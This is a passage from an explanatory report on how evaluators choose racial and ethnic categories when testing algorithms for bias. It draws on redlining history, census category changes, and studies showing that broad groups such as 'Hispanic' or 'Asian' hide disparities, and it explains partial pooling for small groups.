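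They also averaged each model's score over all ten cities. A 4-point gap in five cities and no gap in the other five would give the same average as a 2-point gap in all ten. If a model favoured white users in some cities and Black users in others, the average could hide both effects, just as the minority share did in the five-tract city.

Twitter's older audit of its own timeline, based on posts from September 2021, also tested only the Black and white shares of each county's population. Belli and colleagues estimated that a county's share of amplified users was 1.2 points lower when its non-Hispanic white share was 10 points higher, and about 0.6 points higher when its non-Hispanic Black share was 10 points higher. These estimates give more weight to counties with more Twitter users.

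The published figures can be used to calculate how much of the white result is due to Black residents. Dividing a regression's R² (the proportion of variation it explains) by its coefficient gives the covariance relative to the outcome's variance. This is −0.91 for the non-Hispanic white share (0.1115 ÷ −0.1222) and +0.16 for the non-Hispanic Black share (0.0092 ÷ 0.0561). The covariances for all groups must add to zero, so the remaining groups have a combined covariance of +0.75.

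Hispanic, Asian and other residents thus account for about four-fifths of the association with the white share, but the audit did not test any of these groups separately. This doesn't mean that Twitter's algorithm favoured them, because Belli and colleagues didn't adjust for whether counties were urban or rural, which could affect both who lives in a county and how visible its users are. They released their dataset, so other researchers can test each group separately.

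### Does a city's region reveal which group to test?

A quick way to choose a variable by region, close to what Einarsson and colleagues expected, is to test the Hispanic share in the Southwest and the Black share in the Southeast. This often selects a large local group, but there are important exceptions.

Miami is in the Southeast and more than 70% Hispanic. In Los Angeles, Samad and colleagues found more than twice as many significant results for Black buyers as for Hispanic buyers. In the areas of Fresno that PredPol targeted most, the Hispanic share rose more in percentage points, but the Black share doubled, a far larger proportional increase. An evaluator who followed the rule in Fresno would have missed the increase in the Black share.

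Texas is hard to classify because it belongs to both regions. San Antonio fits the rule for the Southwest, but in Jacksonville, in East Texas, at least 83% of Black residents lived in block groups that PredPol targeted more than 7,500 times in two years, while the figure for white residents may have been as low as 23%. PredPol's maker told The Markup that the Jacksonville police had set up too many daily shifts, which generated extra forecasts. That would explain the high number of forecasts better than it explains why they fell mostly where Black people lived.

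The rule also doesn't cover the rest of the country. In Portage, Michigan, PredPol made the most forecasts for areas where an unusually large share of residents were Black. But in the Northeast city in the ResourceRouter study, testing the Hispanic share of residents flagged several burglary inputs, while testing the Black share flagged none.

The Markup's results for 38 places suggest how much an evaluator could miss by testing for only one group. If its separate counts for Black and Hispanic residents are comparable with its combined count, both groups were over-represented in the most-targeted areas in 14 places, only Black residents in 11 and only Hispanic residents in 7. The Markup published its data for every place, so researchers could check whether region predicts which group was affected.

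## What does the history of redlining say about which group to measure?

Neither a city's region nor the size of its largest groups reliably shows which race variable to use. Einarsson and colleagues also suggested looking at a city's history, and gave redlining as an example. Redlining means refusing or restricting credit to a neighbourhood, often because of who lives there. The best-known records are maps that a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), drew in the 1930s. An evaluator can use these maps to learn which groups the property industry of the time regarded as a risk, and then test for bias against those groups. Some evaluators use the grades that the maps gave to neighbourhoods as the variable.

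### What the assessors wrote about residents

HOLC began in 1933 by refinancing the mortgages of homeowners who had fallen behind in the Depression. From 1935 to 1940 it also graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk, from A (green on the maps) through B (blue) and C (yellow) to D (red). Local brokers and appraisers supplied most of the judgments. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Cleveland 19 estate agents helped inspect and describe 189 areas, and a smaller group of officials and business people then reviewed the whole map.

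The assessors filled in a form for each area, covering the age and condition of the houses, residents' incomes, and the percentages who were Black or foreign-born. The form also asked about the "infiltration" of such groups. HOLC's standard description of a C area mentioned "infiltration of a lower grade population", and in D areas the same changes had already happened.

Many of these forms survive in Mapping Inequality, a free online archive that the University of Richmond (2023) describes as the largest collection of HOLC's maps. The assessors objected to different groups in different cities:

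- **Tacoma, Washington.** One area might have been a "low yellow", an assessor wrote, except for "the number of Negroes and low class Foreign families" living there. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, quote this as a case where race seems to have decided the grade.
- **Los Angeles.** The form for Boyle Heights, which HOLC graded D, listed Jewish, Mexican, Japanese and Italian residents among others, and called the area "honeycombed with diverse and subversive racial elements".
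- **Camden, New Jersey.** The Merchantville neighbourhood got an A although it bordered a Black neighbourhood. The assessor's reason, which NCRC's *Inequality map* quotes, was that high walls separated the two.

These comments are more useful than the grades for choosing a group, because a D could also reflect old houses and low rents. Markley argues in *City Survey Program* that the maps and forms are better evidence of how the property industry thought about race and place than of how lenders made particular decisions. This claim is narrower than the popular one, but it is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which groups the industry singled out.

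### How the census lost sight of Mexican Americans

Matching a group named in the 1930s to a present-day race variable can be difficult, and Mexican Americans are the hardest case. The 1930 census listed "Mexican" as a race. Census-takers were told to use it for people who were born in Mexico, or whose parents were, unless they were "definitely" white, Black, Indian, Chinese or Japanese. The Census Bureau dropped the category after protests from the Mexican government and Mexican Americans. In 1940 it told census-takers to record Mexicans as white unless they were clearly Indian or of some other race.

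If a neighbourhood of 1,000 people had 600 Mexican immigrants and their children, 100 Black residents and 300 white residents of other origins, its non-white share would be 70% if the 1930 census recorded all 600 as Mexican. In 1940 the share would be 10%, even if nobody had moved, because the census then counted the 600 as white. The Census Bureau relied on partial substitutes, such as counting people with Spanish surnames in five southwestern states, until it began asking everyone about Hispanic origin in 1980.

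The 1930 category is also narrower than today's Hispanic category, so an evaluator can't simply join the two into one series. The 1930 category left out people whose grandparents came from Mexico, families who had lived in the Southwest since before it became part of the United States, and everyone with roots in Puerto Rico or Cuba.

HOLC's forms have a related gap. Strictly speaking, neither the Black nor the foreign-born percentage included a child born in Los Angeles to Mexican parents. Markley has converted the forms into downloadable tables, which makes it easy to use the percentages alone. An evaluator who did so in a southwestern city could miss the group that the assessors complained about most, and would need to read the written comments as well.

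Census race categories do not identify Jewish or Italian residents. The census does not ask about religion, so an evaluator has no official count of Jewish residents to use in a test. Italian Americans count as white, but an evaluator could estimate the Italian share of the population from the ACS question on ancestry.

### Who lived in the red areas?

Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues matched the maps to 1930 census records for eight large northern cities and two boroughs of New York. Their figures for D areas can give opposite impressions:

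| 1930, ten northern places | Share |
|---|---|
| Black residents who lived in areas later graded D | 97% |
| White residents who lived in areas later graded D | 49% |
| Residents of D areas who were white | 82% |
| Homeowners in D areas who were white | 92% |

Nearly all Black residents lived in areas that HOLC would colour red, but most residents of those areas were white, because these cities had about nine times as many white people as Black people. In 131 of the 204 red areas in the sample, the Black share of the population was below the sample average of 4.3%. Assessors estimated that, on average, about half the residents of these areas were foreign.

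The sample includes no city in the South or West, so it can't show how HOLC graded Mexican or Asian neighbourhoods. Aaronson and colleagues used a larger collection of 149 maps that covers more of the country but lacks Los Angeles.

### Did the maps cause the damage or record it?

Black neighbourhoods that HOLC coloured red went on to have lower home ownership and house values than other neighbourhoods. That alone doesn't prove the maps did harm, because these neighbourhoods were already poorer before HOLC graded them.

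Aaronson and colleagues tried to isolate the maps' effect by comparing people who lived within a quarter of a mile of a border between grades, on opposite sides. These neighbours already differed before the maps existed. Along borders between C and D areas, the Black share was 2.5 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910 and 6.2 points higher in 1930. The researchers therefore drew a grid over each city and selected the lines where HOLC had drawn no border. They gave the most weight to lines where the two sides had differed in similar ways to those at real borders up to 1930.

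In 1930 the Black share differed by 6.2 points across the real borders and by 5.3 points across the imaginary ones. By 1970 the figures were 11.3 and −0.7. The estimated effect of the lower grade is the change in the distance between them:

(11.3 − (−0.7)) − (6.2 − 5.3) = 11.1 percentage points

The same calculation for 2010 gives 1.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Effects on home ownership, house values and rents also mostly shrank after about 1980. The researchers estimate that the maps could explain 15% to 30% of the difference in Black share between whole C and D neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, which would leave most of the difference to other causes.

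They found a similar pattern along borders between B and C areas, where almost no Black people lived on either side in 1930. By 1970, the Black share was more than 8 percentage points higher on the C side. An evaluator who looks only at red areas would miss this difference.

The method assumes that the imaginary borders show what would have happened at the real ones without the maps. Fishback and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if the assessors knew things about a neighbourhood's prospects that the census didn't record. Some evidence suggests they did. During the 1930s, house prices grew 46% more in areas the assessors expected to improve than in those they expected to decline, although some of the forecasts were made late in the decade, after much of that change had happened.

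Aaronson and colleagues have a good reply, based on comparing whole cities. HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so they compared 27 mapped cities just above the cutoff with 26 unmapped ones just below it. Between 1930 and 1980, home ownership rose from 48% to 55% in the mapped cities and from 46% to 58% in the unmapped ones, so the mapped cities gained 5 percentage points less. The Black share also rose faster in the mapped cities. An assessor's skill at judging neighbourhoods can't explain a difference between whole cities. But the sample is small, and results from small cities might not apply to Chicago or Detroit.

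Hillier (2003), in *Redlining and the Home Owners’ Loan Corporation*, doubted that the maps had much effect on lenders. Using mortgage records for individual addresses in Philadelphia, Hillier found that the grades did not explain where lenders made loans, although interest rates were higher in red areas. Lenders had been avoiding such areas before HOLC made its maps, and few people outside the government received a copy.

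### Did HOLC give Black areas worse grades because of race?

Researchers also disagree about whether HOLC graded Black neighbourhoods D because Black people lived there or because the neighbourhoods were poor. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues found that D-graded areas with larger Black populations had lower incomes and cheaper houses than other D-graded areas. They argue that the reverse should be true if HOLC had been marking down prosperous Black areas.

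They did find a cluster of Black households just on the red side of the C–D borders, which suggests that assessors drew some lines to include them. Moving every such border 100 metres into the red area would have shifted about 20% of the Black households in their sample of single-family homes from D to C. Shifting only the unexpected cluster would have affected 392 households, or about 3%. The paper's summary gives the range as 4% to 20%.

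This is a reasonable estimate of how much the exact position of the borders mattered, but weaker evidence that race had little influence on the grades. To judge which areas would have got a D anyway, the researchers built an index of economic distress from seven characteristics they treated as non-racial. One was the share of residents born abroad, so the index counts prejudice against immigrants as ordinary lending risk. The researchers also fitted the index's weights to the grades HOLC gave. If assessors marked areas down for having Black residents, and those areas were poor, the index would count some of that penalty as an effect of poverty.

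Both sides agree that racism shaped where Black people could live and that nearly all Black residents of these cities lived in areas the maps marked red. An evaluator therefore has good reason to test the Black share, whichever side is right about the maps. The dispute matters more to an evaluator who finds a disparity along an old HOLC border and wants to explain it.

### The Federal Housing Administration and racial covenants

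HOLC lent widely to Black homeowners. It had made about 90% of its loans before it began making the maps, and in 1940 Black households had 4.5% of its mortgages, the same as their share of nonfarm homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934 to insure mortgages from private lenders, was much more exclusionary. In its 1934 manual, the FHA warned against "the ingress of undesirable racial or nationality groups". By 1949 it was insuring mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

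The FHA destroyed its records of where the insured homes were, so for *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2021), Fishback, Rose and colleagues searched county archives in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. They found more than 16,000 loans that HOLC had made or the FHA had insured. The FHA had largely avoided the poorer central areas where most Black borrowers lived, both before and after HOLC drew its maps. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) reports that in Baltimore they found only 25 Black households with FHA-insured loans, compared with hundreds of HOLC loans to Black borrowers.

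Many of the 25 were in Morgan Park, a prosperous Black neighbourhood whose deeds barred white residents. Such clauses, called racial covenants, far more often barred Black people, and some also barred Jewish, Asian or Mexican people. HOLC's assessors often listed racial covenants as a "favorable influence" on a neighbourhood. Courts enforced the covenants until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1948.

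The FHA had its own race variable. In 1935 it instructed mapmakers to mark every block where at least 10% of households were non-white, and to treat four or more such blocks together as a non-white area. From 1942 it could also use block figures from the 1940 census, which counted most Mexican Americans as white. A map based on those figures would not have marked a Mexican American block as non-white. Local FHA staff may well have treated the block as undesirable anyway, but an evaluator couldn't tell that from the map.

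The FHA's role also makes the HOLC maps less useful as a record of who was shut out. In Chicago, one of the few cities where an FHA map survives, Aaronson and colleagues found that the two agencies gave the same grade to areas with 82% of the population. They accept that their estimates capture the effects of both agencies wherever the borders coincide. Researchers can't check how often the borders coincide in most cities, because the FHA maps are lost.

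### Using history to choose a group

The simplest way to use this history is to add groups to a test. The Boyle Heights form gives an evaluator in Los Angeles a reason to test the Hispanic and Asian shares as well as the Black share, even if one of those groups is small in the area the system covers. The test would use current ACS or census figures, so it would still measure how the system treats people who live there now.

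The residents an assessor described may have left long ago. The government removed Boyle Heights's Japanese residents in 1942, the area lost most of its Jewish residents after the Second World War, and it is now overwhelmingly Hispanic. National figures can hide this turnover. On the D side of C–D borders, 22.4% of residents were foreign-born in 1930, 8.8% in 1970 and 21.8% in 2010. The 1930 and 2010 figures are almost the same, but the immigrants of 1930 were mostly European and those of 2010 mostly Latin American and Asian.

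A group's absence from redlining records is a poor reason to leave it out of a bias test. HOLC's assessors in Houston recorded nothing about Vietnamese or Salvadoran residents because hardly any lived there at the time. Many suburbs in the South and West have no HOLC forms. Las Vegas had only about 5,000 people in 1930, far below HOLC's cutoff, and much of the land around Phoenix and Dallas that is now suburban was farmland or desert. These places may still have been redlined, even though HOLC didn't map them. The FHA did much of its business in new suburbs, often with covenants in place, so an evaluator there should look for old deeds instead of HOLC grades.

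The numerical evidence is also much stronger for some groups than others. The border study measured effects on the Black share of residents and the housing market. It had no figures for Mexican Americans, whom the census mostly did not identify separately from 1940 to 1970. For Mexican Americans, an evaluator has to rely mainly on what assessors and developers wrote.

### Using the old grade as the variable

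An evaluator can instead skip present-day race data and compare areas by HOLC grade. The Markup compared areas by both present-day race data and HOLC grade in a 2022 study of home internet service. It collected more than 800,000 offers from AT&T, CenturyLink, EarthLink and Verizon in 38 cities and found all four companies often charged the same price for very different speeds. Some homes could get at least 200 megabits per second, while others in the same city were offered less than 25.

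The Markup then found that the neighbourhoods with the worst offers had lower median incomes in nine out of ten cities. In two-thirds of the cities with enough data to compare, the worst offers went disproportionately to the neighbourhoods with the smallest share of white residents. The HOLC grades gave the most consistent result, since areas graded D got worse offers in all 22 cities with digitised maps.

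It would be easy to conclude that the grade is a more sensitive test for racial bias. But the results cover different sets of cities, and the grade measures something else. HOLC gave low grades to areas with old houses and poor residents, and the age of an area could affect how much it costs to replace the wiring. The Black share, meanwhile, has become much less closely tied to the grade:

| Black share of residents | D areas | C areas |
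|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 46.2% | 30.7% |
| 2010 | 35.7% | 29.0% |

In 1930, the Black share of the population was on average almost ten times as high in D areas as in C areas, but by 2010 it was only about 1.2 times as high. On the B side of borders with C areas, the Black share rose from less than 1% in 1930 to 32% in 2010.

An invented city shows how far the two variables can diverge. It has five areas with equal numbers of homes and two internet companies:

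| Area | HOLC grade | Minority share today | Slow offers, company X | Slow offers, company Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | D | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | B | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | B | 85% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Not mapped | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Company X makes slow offers to 50% of homes in mostly minority areas and 10% elsewhere. A test by HOLC grade would show no difference, because the figure is 30% in both D and B areas. It would also leave out area 5. Company Y has neglected the old red areas, whoever lives there now. The grade test shows this clearly, with slow offers to 50% of homes in D areas and 10% in B areas, but a test by race would show slow offers to 23% of homes in mostly minority areas and 30% in the others.

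The HOLC grade is therefore useful for testing whether a company's investment still follows the pattern of the 1930s. It can't replace a race variable for testing whether Black or Hispanic residents get worse treatment today. The Markup was right to report both. AT&T called the analysis "fundamentally flawed" because it left out the company's discounts for poorer households, but discounts don't change connection speeds.

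In small cities the grade may barely distinguish one area from another. In the smaller mapped cities that Aaronson and colleagues studied, almost 90% of census tracts had a C or D, which leaves few better-graded areas for comparison. Old HOLC borders also cut across modern tracts. The Markup could avoid this problem because it had a street address for each internet offer and could place it on the old map. An evaluator with only tract-level data would have to decide how much of a tract must lie in a red area for the tract to count as redlined, and a different threshold could change the result.

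## What do broad groups such as "minority" hide?

HOLC's assessors distinguished between Mexican, Italian, Japanese and Jewish residents. Most race variables today are much broader. "Hispanic" covers people with roots in about twenty countries, and "minority" is broader still. In the earlier five-tract city, opposite disparities for Black and Hispanic areas cancelled out when the two groups were combined into a minority share. A broad group can also look fairly treated because the people treated badly are a small part of it.

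### How a small group disappears into an average

Suppose an insurer's software checks claims for fraud, and an evaluator counts how often it wrongly flags honest ones:

| Customers | Honest claims | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All Hispanic | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Mexican | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| Cuban | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Dominican | 50 | 24 | 48% |

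The Hispanic and white error rates are equal, but the software flags almost half of the honest claims from Dominican customers. Their claims are 5% of the Hispanic total, so they add 2.4 percentage points to the Hispanic error rate. If the software flagged all of them, the Hispanic rate would be only 12.6%.

The result also depends on the mix of Hispanic customers in each city. If 800 of the 1,000 Hispanic claims came from Dominican customers and 200 from Mexican customers, the same software would have a Hispanic error rate of 40%. It would pass the test in one city and fail badly in another, although its error rate for each group was the same in both.

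### Twenty-six groups in one Boston hospital

The best-known evidence that this happens in practice comes from medicine. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) tested five scores that predict patients' outcomes on 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Two were established formulas based on age and vital signs. The other three were machine-learning models that the researchers trained, one each for predicting hospital admission, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

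Patients could describe themselves broadly, for example as "Asian", or more narrowly, as "Asian - Chinese". This produced 4 broad groups and 26 detailed ones. The detailed groups ranged in size from 250 Cuban patients to 117,403 white patients who gave no further detail.

The researchers measured the machine-learning models' accuracy in four ways, which gave 48 combinations of outcome, measure and broad group. In 34 of them, at least one detailed group differed significantly from its broad group. For example, the model for hospital admission was less accurate for Mexican and Colombian patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and more accurate for Salvadoran patients.

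Movva and colleagues then asked whether accuracy varied more between the broad groups or within them. They compared the standard deviation across the four broad groups with the average standard deviation across the detailed groups within each. The variation within broad groups was larger in 9 of 12 comparisons, and sometimes more than twice as large. Small groups have noisier results, which could exaggerate the variation within broad groups. When the researchers reduced the broad groups to a similar size, however, the variation within them was still larger in the same nine comparisons.

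Some of this variation reflects how often each group had the outcome rather than how well the model ranked the group's patients. The false positive rate varied significantly within every broad group for every outcome, while AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, varied significantly in only 6 of 12 cases. The cause of the variation matters for fixing a model, but it matters less to the patients affected. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital classified as white, were admitted less often than other white patients, and the model missed more of those who did need admission.

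The data are less informative about Black and white patients, because the records listed only the broad category for 83% of visits by Black patients and 92% of visits by white patients. The study also covers only one hospital, and Movva and colleagues expect the pattern to differ elsewhere.

### Do other studies find the same?

Two later studies tested PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for estimating a person's ten-year risk of heart disease. Both compared the number of cases the equations predicted with the number that occurred, expressed as a ratio, where 1 means the two numbers match.

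*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 542,848 adults in Southern California. The basic equation's ratio of predicted to observed risk was 1.18 for Asian patients overall, but ranged from 1.04 for a group including Cambodian, Thai and Indonesian patients to 1.39 for Korean patients. The ratio was 0.86 for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, so the equation underestimated their risk.

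Researchers have often merged Pacific Islanders with Asian people. If we weight the two groups by their numbers of cases, the merged ratio would be roughly 1.15. A doctor who saw only that figure would think the equation overestimated risk, even though it underestimated risk among Pacific Islanders.

*Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) found smaller differences among Hispanic patients in Northern California, with ratios of 1.06 to 1.19, compared with 1.23 to 1.54 among Asian subgroups. This limits the Boston findings, since splitting a broad group doesn't always reveal much. However, 48% of the Hispanic patients were Mexican and 50% were in an "other Hispanic" group, which included every origin with fewer than 200 patients. Only 861 were Puerto Rican, and 44 of those developed heart disease. The study could easily have missed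 a problem affecting Dominican or Guatemalan patients.

### "Hispanic", "Asian" and "Black" mean different people in different places

The Boston and Northern California studies both report results for Hispanic patients, but they describe very different populations:

| Share of Hispanic patients | Boston | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 5% | 48% |
| Puerto Rican | 31% | 2% |
| Dominican | 23% | Not listed separately |
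| Cuban | 2% | Not listed separately |
| Other or unspecified | 40% | 50% |

Hispanic groups differ in ways that software can detect. Puerto Ricans are US citizens by birth, whereas many Guatemalan and Dominican residents are immigrants with short US credit histories. A lender's model could treat Puerto Ricans very differently from the other two groups without using data on ethnicity.

The Hispanic category also includes people of every race. Police may treat an Afro-Latino resident the same way they treat other Black residents, but a test with a single Hispanic group averages that resident's outcomes with those of white Cubans. The Boston hospital recorded race and ethnicity in a single field, so a Black Dominican patient could appear as Dominican or as Black, but not both.

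The category "Asian" combines groups with very different incomes and some differences in health. Au and colleagues cite median household incomes of about $44,000 for Burmese Americans and $119,000 for Indian Americans. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) analyses national survey data in which 11.2% of Asian Indian adults had diabetes, compared with 8.4% of those in an "other Asian" group.

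The category "Asian" also covers different groups in different countries. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) reports that adjusting equations that predict lung function for race cut the average error for Asian people by 23% to 48% in British data, but raised it by 2% to 19% in American data. One likely reason is that most Asian people in Britain have South Asian roots, while the US Asian population is more mixed.

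A chatbot's answers about "Asian" people may mainly reflect only some of the groups that the census includes in that category. *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (2025) found that a language model's health information about Asian Americans in general most resembled what it produced for Chinese, Taiwanese and Korean Americans. If housing advice follows the same pattern, a test that describes a home buyer only as "Asian" might reveal little about how a chatbot treats Filipino buyers.

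"Black" combines African Americans whose families have been in the country for centuries with recent immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean. In Boston it also includes a large Cape Verdean community. Movva and colleagues found that Black patients who named a more specific group had fewer other illnesses than those who didn't, possibly because more of them were immigrants, who tend to be healthier on arrival.

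### Dearborn's white majority

In Dearborn, a suburb of Detroit, the white category hides the Arab population. The New Arab's *How the US census affects Arab voting rights* (2021) reported that the census counted the city as more than 90% white, although it is often called the Arab capital of North America. In federal data, people of Middle Eastern or North African origin still count as white.

About 3.5 million people nationally reported Middle Eastern or North African descent in write-in answers to the 2020 census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Lebanese, Iranian and Egyptian Populations Represented Nearly Half of the MENA Population* (2023). ClickOnDetroit's *Census data shows Arab American population in Dearborn now makes up majority* (2023) put people of this descent at 54.5% of Dearborn's residents. Matthew Jaber Stiffler of the Center for Arab Narratives told the outlet that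 the true figure was probably closer to 70%, based on enrolment in the city's schools. Experts interviewed by Michigan Public (2024) also thought that relying on write-in answers had led to an undercount.

A test of the non-white share in Dearborn would therefore leave out the city's largest minority. It could also understate disparities for other groups, because the white comparison group would include Arab residents. Suppose police stop 10 of every 100 white residents who aren't Arab, 30 of every 100 Arab residents and 25 of every 100 Black residents. If 60% of the people counted as white are Arab, the white rate is 22 per 100. The gap between Black and white residents is then 3 stops per 100, but it would be 15 if the white group excluded Arab residents.

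An evaluator can partly correct for this with the write-in answers. The Redistricting Data Hub's *Reports on Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) Populations* include counts of the detailed groups for cities and counties. Those counts could show that Dearborn needs a separate test, but comparing its neighbourhoods would require figures for smaller areas.

### Why Britain dropped "BAME" and Brazil adopted "negro"

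For many years, British institutions published figures for "BAME" people, meaning Black, Asian and minority ethnic. The label grew out of anti-racist campaigning in which different minorities organised together. It gave employers and public bodies a simple way to compare everyone who might face racial discrimination with the white majority.

In 2022 the UK government stopped using the term "BAME" (Black, Asian and minority ethnic). Laux and Nisar (2022), in *Why we've stopped using the term 'BAME' in government*, give school results as an example. In 2019, Chinese, Indian and Bangladeshi pupils were more likely than average to get strong passes in English and maths, while some other minority groups did worse. A single BAME figure would have hidden these differences. The term also emphasised Black and Asian people over others, such as Gypsy, Roma and Traveller groups. British broadcasters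 dropped it too, after research in which some people argued that it let organisations "average out" their figures and hide a lack of representation.

The government has stopped using the label and now prefers to report on the specific groups in the census, but it still allows "ethnic minorities" where a combined term is unavoidable. Marsha de Cordova, then Labour's equalities spokesperson, also called the label unhelpful, but told The Independent that changing it did not remove the need to discuss structural racism.

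Brazil, by contrast, combines two of its census categories. People can describe themselves as *preto* (black) or *pardo* (brown or mixed), among other options, and a 2010 law groups both as the *negro* population. According to the Brazilian government's *Boletim Temático População Negra*, this group had 112.7 million people in the 2022 census, a majority of the country. The bulletin argues for equality policies by contrasting that majority with the group's small presence in positions of power. Many Black activists also wanted a joint category because they thought separate ones encouraged people to distance themselves from Blackness and made a shared identity harder to build.

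The Brazilian grouping *negro* also hides differences. Roughly four-fifths of the people in it are *pardo*, so its average mostly reflects how *pardo* people fare and could obscure worse treatment of *preto* people. *Pardo* is itself a mixed category. Marta Antunes, an official at Brazil's statistics agency, explained in IHU's *Somos todos iguais?* that some Black movements add *pardos* to *pretos*, while some Indigenous movements add them to Indigenous people. The first grouping probably suits Salvador, a centre of Afro-Brazilian culture, better than it suits an Amazonian city where many *pardos* have Indigenous ancestry.

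Brazil's census still publishes separate figures for *preto* and *pardo*, and Britain's does the same for its minority groups. An evaluator in either country can therefore report the combined figure and also check the figure for each group within it.

### The case for broad groups

Many detailed groups are too small to test. If software wrongly flags 2 of 10 honest claims from Honduran customers, its error rate for that group is 20%. But software that flagged 10% of everyone's honest claims would flag at least 2 out of 10 about a quarter of the time. It would flag at least 20 out of 100 only about 0.2% of the time.

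Samples shrink quickly when evaluators divide them further. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Researchers often leave such groups out or merge them into "other". *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), which used data from the same Boston hospital, omitted Native American patients because there were too few.

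Even a broad group can include too few people to test reliably for bias. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), a medical AI system had an AUC of 0.82 for Hispanic patients, compared with 0.93 for Black and 0.92 for Asian patients. But the confidence interval for Hispanic patients ran from 0.77 to 0.92, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the gap was real. Splitting those patients by country of origin would have made the results even less certain.

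Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an evaluator tests 26 groups that a system treats equally, using the usual 5% threshold for each, there is about a 74% chance that at least one will look significantly different, assuming the tests are independent. Movva and colleagues used a stricter threshold to avoid this problem, but that makes real disparities harder to find in small groups.

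Privacy is another reason to combine groups. If a table shows that three Cambodian residents of a census tract defaulted on loans, their neighbours may be able to identify them. Movva and colleagues withheld any diagnosis that occurred fewer than 10 times in a detailed group.

One argument for keeping broad groups is that people in them may face the same exclusion. A landlord who rejects applicants with Spanish surnames probably doesn't ask whether they are Dominican or Colombian. The British housing charity JRHT accepts this reasoning. In *Updating our language around ethnicity and inclusion*, JRHT drops "BAME" and promises to name specific groups where possible, but says it will still group communities together when discussing patterns of racism.

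This argument is good when the harm comes from how others see a person, but weaker when it comes from data such as income, credit history or language, which vary widely within broad groups. Most software uses such data, so evaluators shouldn't assume that people with the same group label face the same risk.

### How small groups can borrow strength

Statisticians have a way to avoid choosing between one broad average and many unreliable small ones. In partial pooling, each group's estimate is a mixture of its own result and the average for related groups:

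estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

The weight w depends on how far we can trust the group's own result:

w = B ÷ (B + S)

B is the variance of the true rates between groups. S is the sampling variance of this group's rate, which falls as the group gets larger. The estimate for a large group therefore stays close to its own rate, while the estimate for a small group moves towards the average.

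Suppose the average error rate is 10% and the true rates of different groups have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so B is 25. Three groups of different sizes all have an observed error rate of 30%:

| People in the group | S | w | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 0.36 | 17% |
| 200 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 30% |

With only 20 people, much of the apparent disparity could be luck, so the estimate falls to 17%. With 2,000 it barely changes.

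An evaluator has to estimate B by checking whether the groups' results differ by more than chance would produce. If they don't, B is close to zero and every group gets roughly the same estimate. The data can help the evaluator judge whether the members of a broad group share the same experience.

Evaluators can also choose which groups' data to use when estimating results for another group. Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that shares information between groups with a characteristic in common. The estimate for Black Dominican residents could then draw on data from both Black and Hispanic residents, so evaluators would not have to assign them to one group or the other. In tests on medical and speech-recognition data, the method was considerably more accurate than analysing each group alone, especially for small groups.

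The drawback of partial pooling is that it makes a group that really is treated differently look a little more like everyone else. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) measured this effect in simulated drug trials where the drug failed in one subgroup. Using the overall average for that subgroup gave an average error of 0.39 on the study's scale. One form of partial pooling reduced that error to 0.09, and analysing the subgroup separately reduced it to zero.

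However, separate analysis did worse when the researchers had to find the problem subgroup themselves. They picked the correct one 51% of the time with separate analysis and 63% with partial pooling. Separate analysis also made the worst-looking subgroup seem much worse than it was. Evaluators looking for bias often don't know in advance which group to worry about either.

The results also depend on the method. In similar simulations, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) found that one form of pooling identified the right subgroup 20% of the time and another did so 66% of the time. An evaluator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

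Partial pooling can still show differences within a broad group. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) applied a partial pooling model to physics students in 19 Asian subgroups. The subgroups' estimated average scores on a test at the start of the course ranged from 35.1% to 50.9%. For 11 of the subgroups, the model gave a probability of more than 95% that the average differed from that of Asian students as a whole.

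Cities could also combine their test results. *SureMap* (2024) proposes a method for organisations that use the same AI model but test it on their own data. If ten police departments used the same forecasting software, each might have too few Dominican neighbourhoods to test alone, but could combine its results with those of the other nine. The cities would all have to record the group and define it in the same way. Pooling could not show how a system treats Arab residents of Dearborn, for example, if every dataset lists them only as white.

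## Which categories do laws require, and what if nobody was asked their race?

Evaluators often have little control over which racial and ethnic categories are in their data. Some laws specify the categories. In many other cases, nobody asked people their race, so evaluators have to estimate it from names and addresses or rely on what a police officer or court clerk wrote down.

### New York City's list for hiring software

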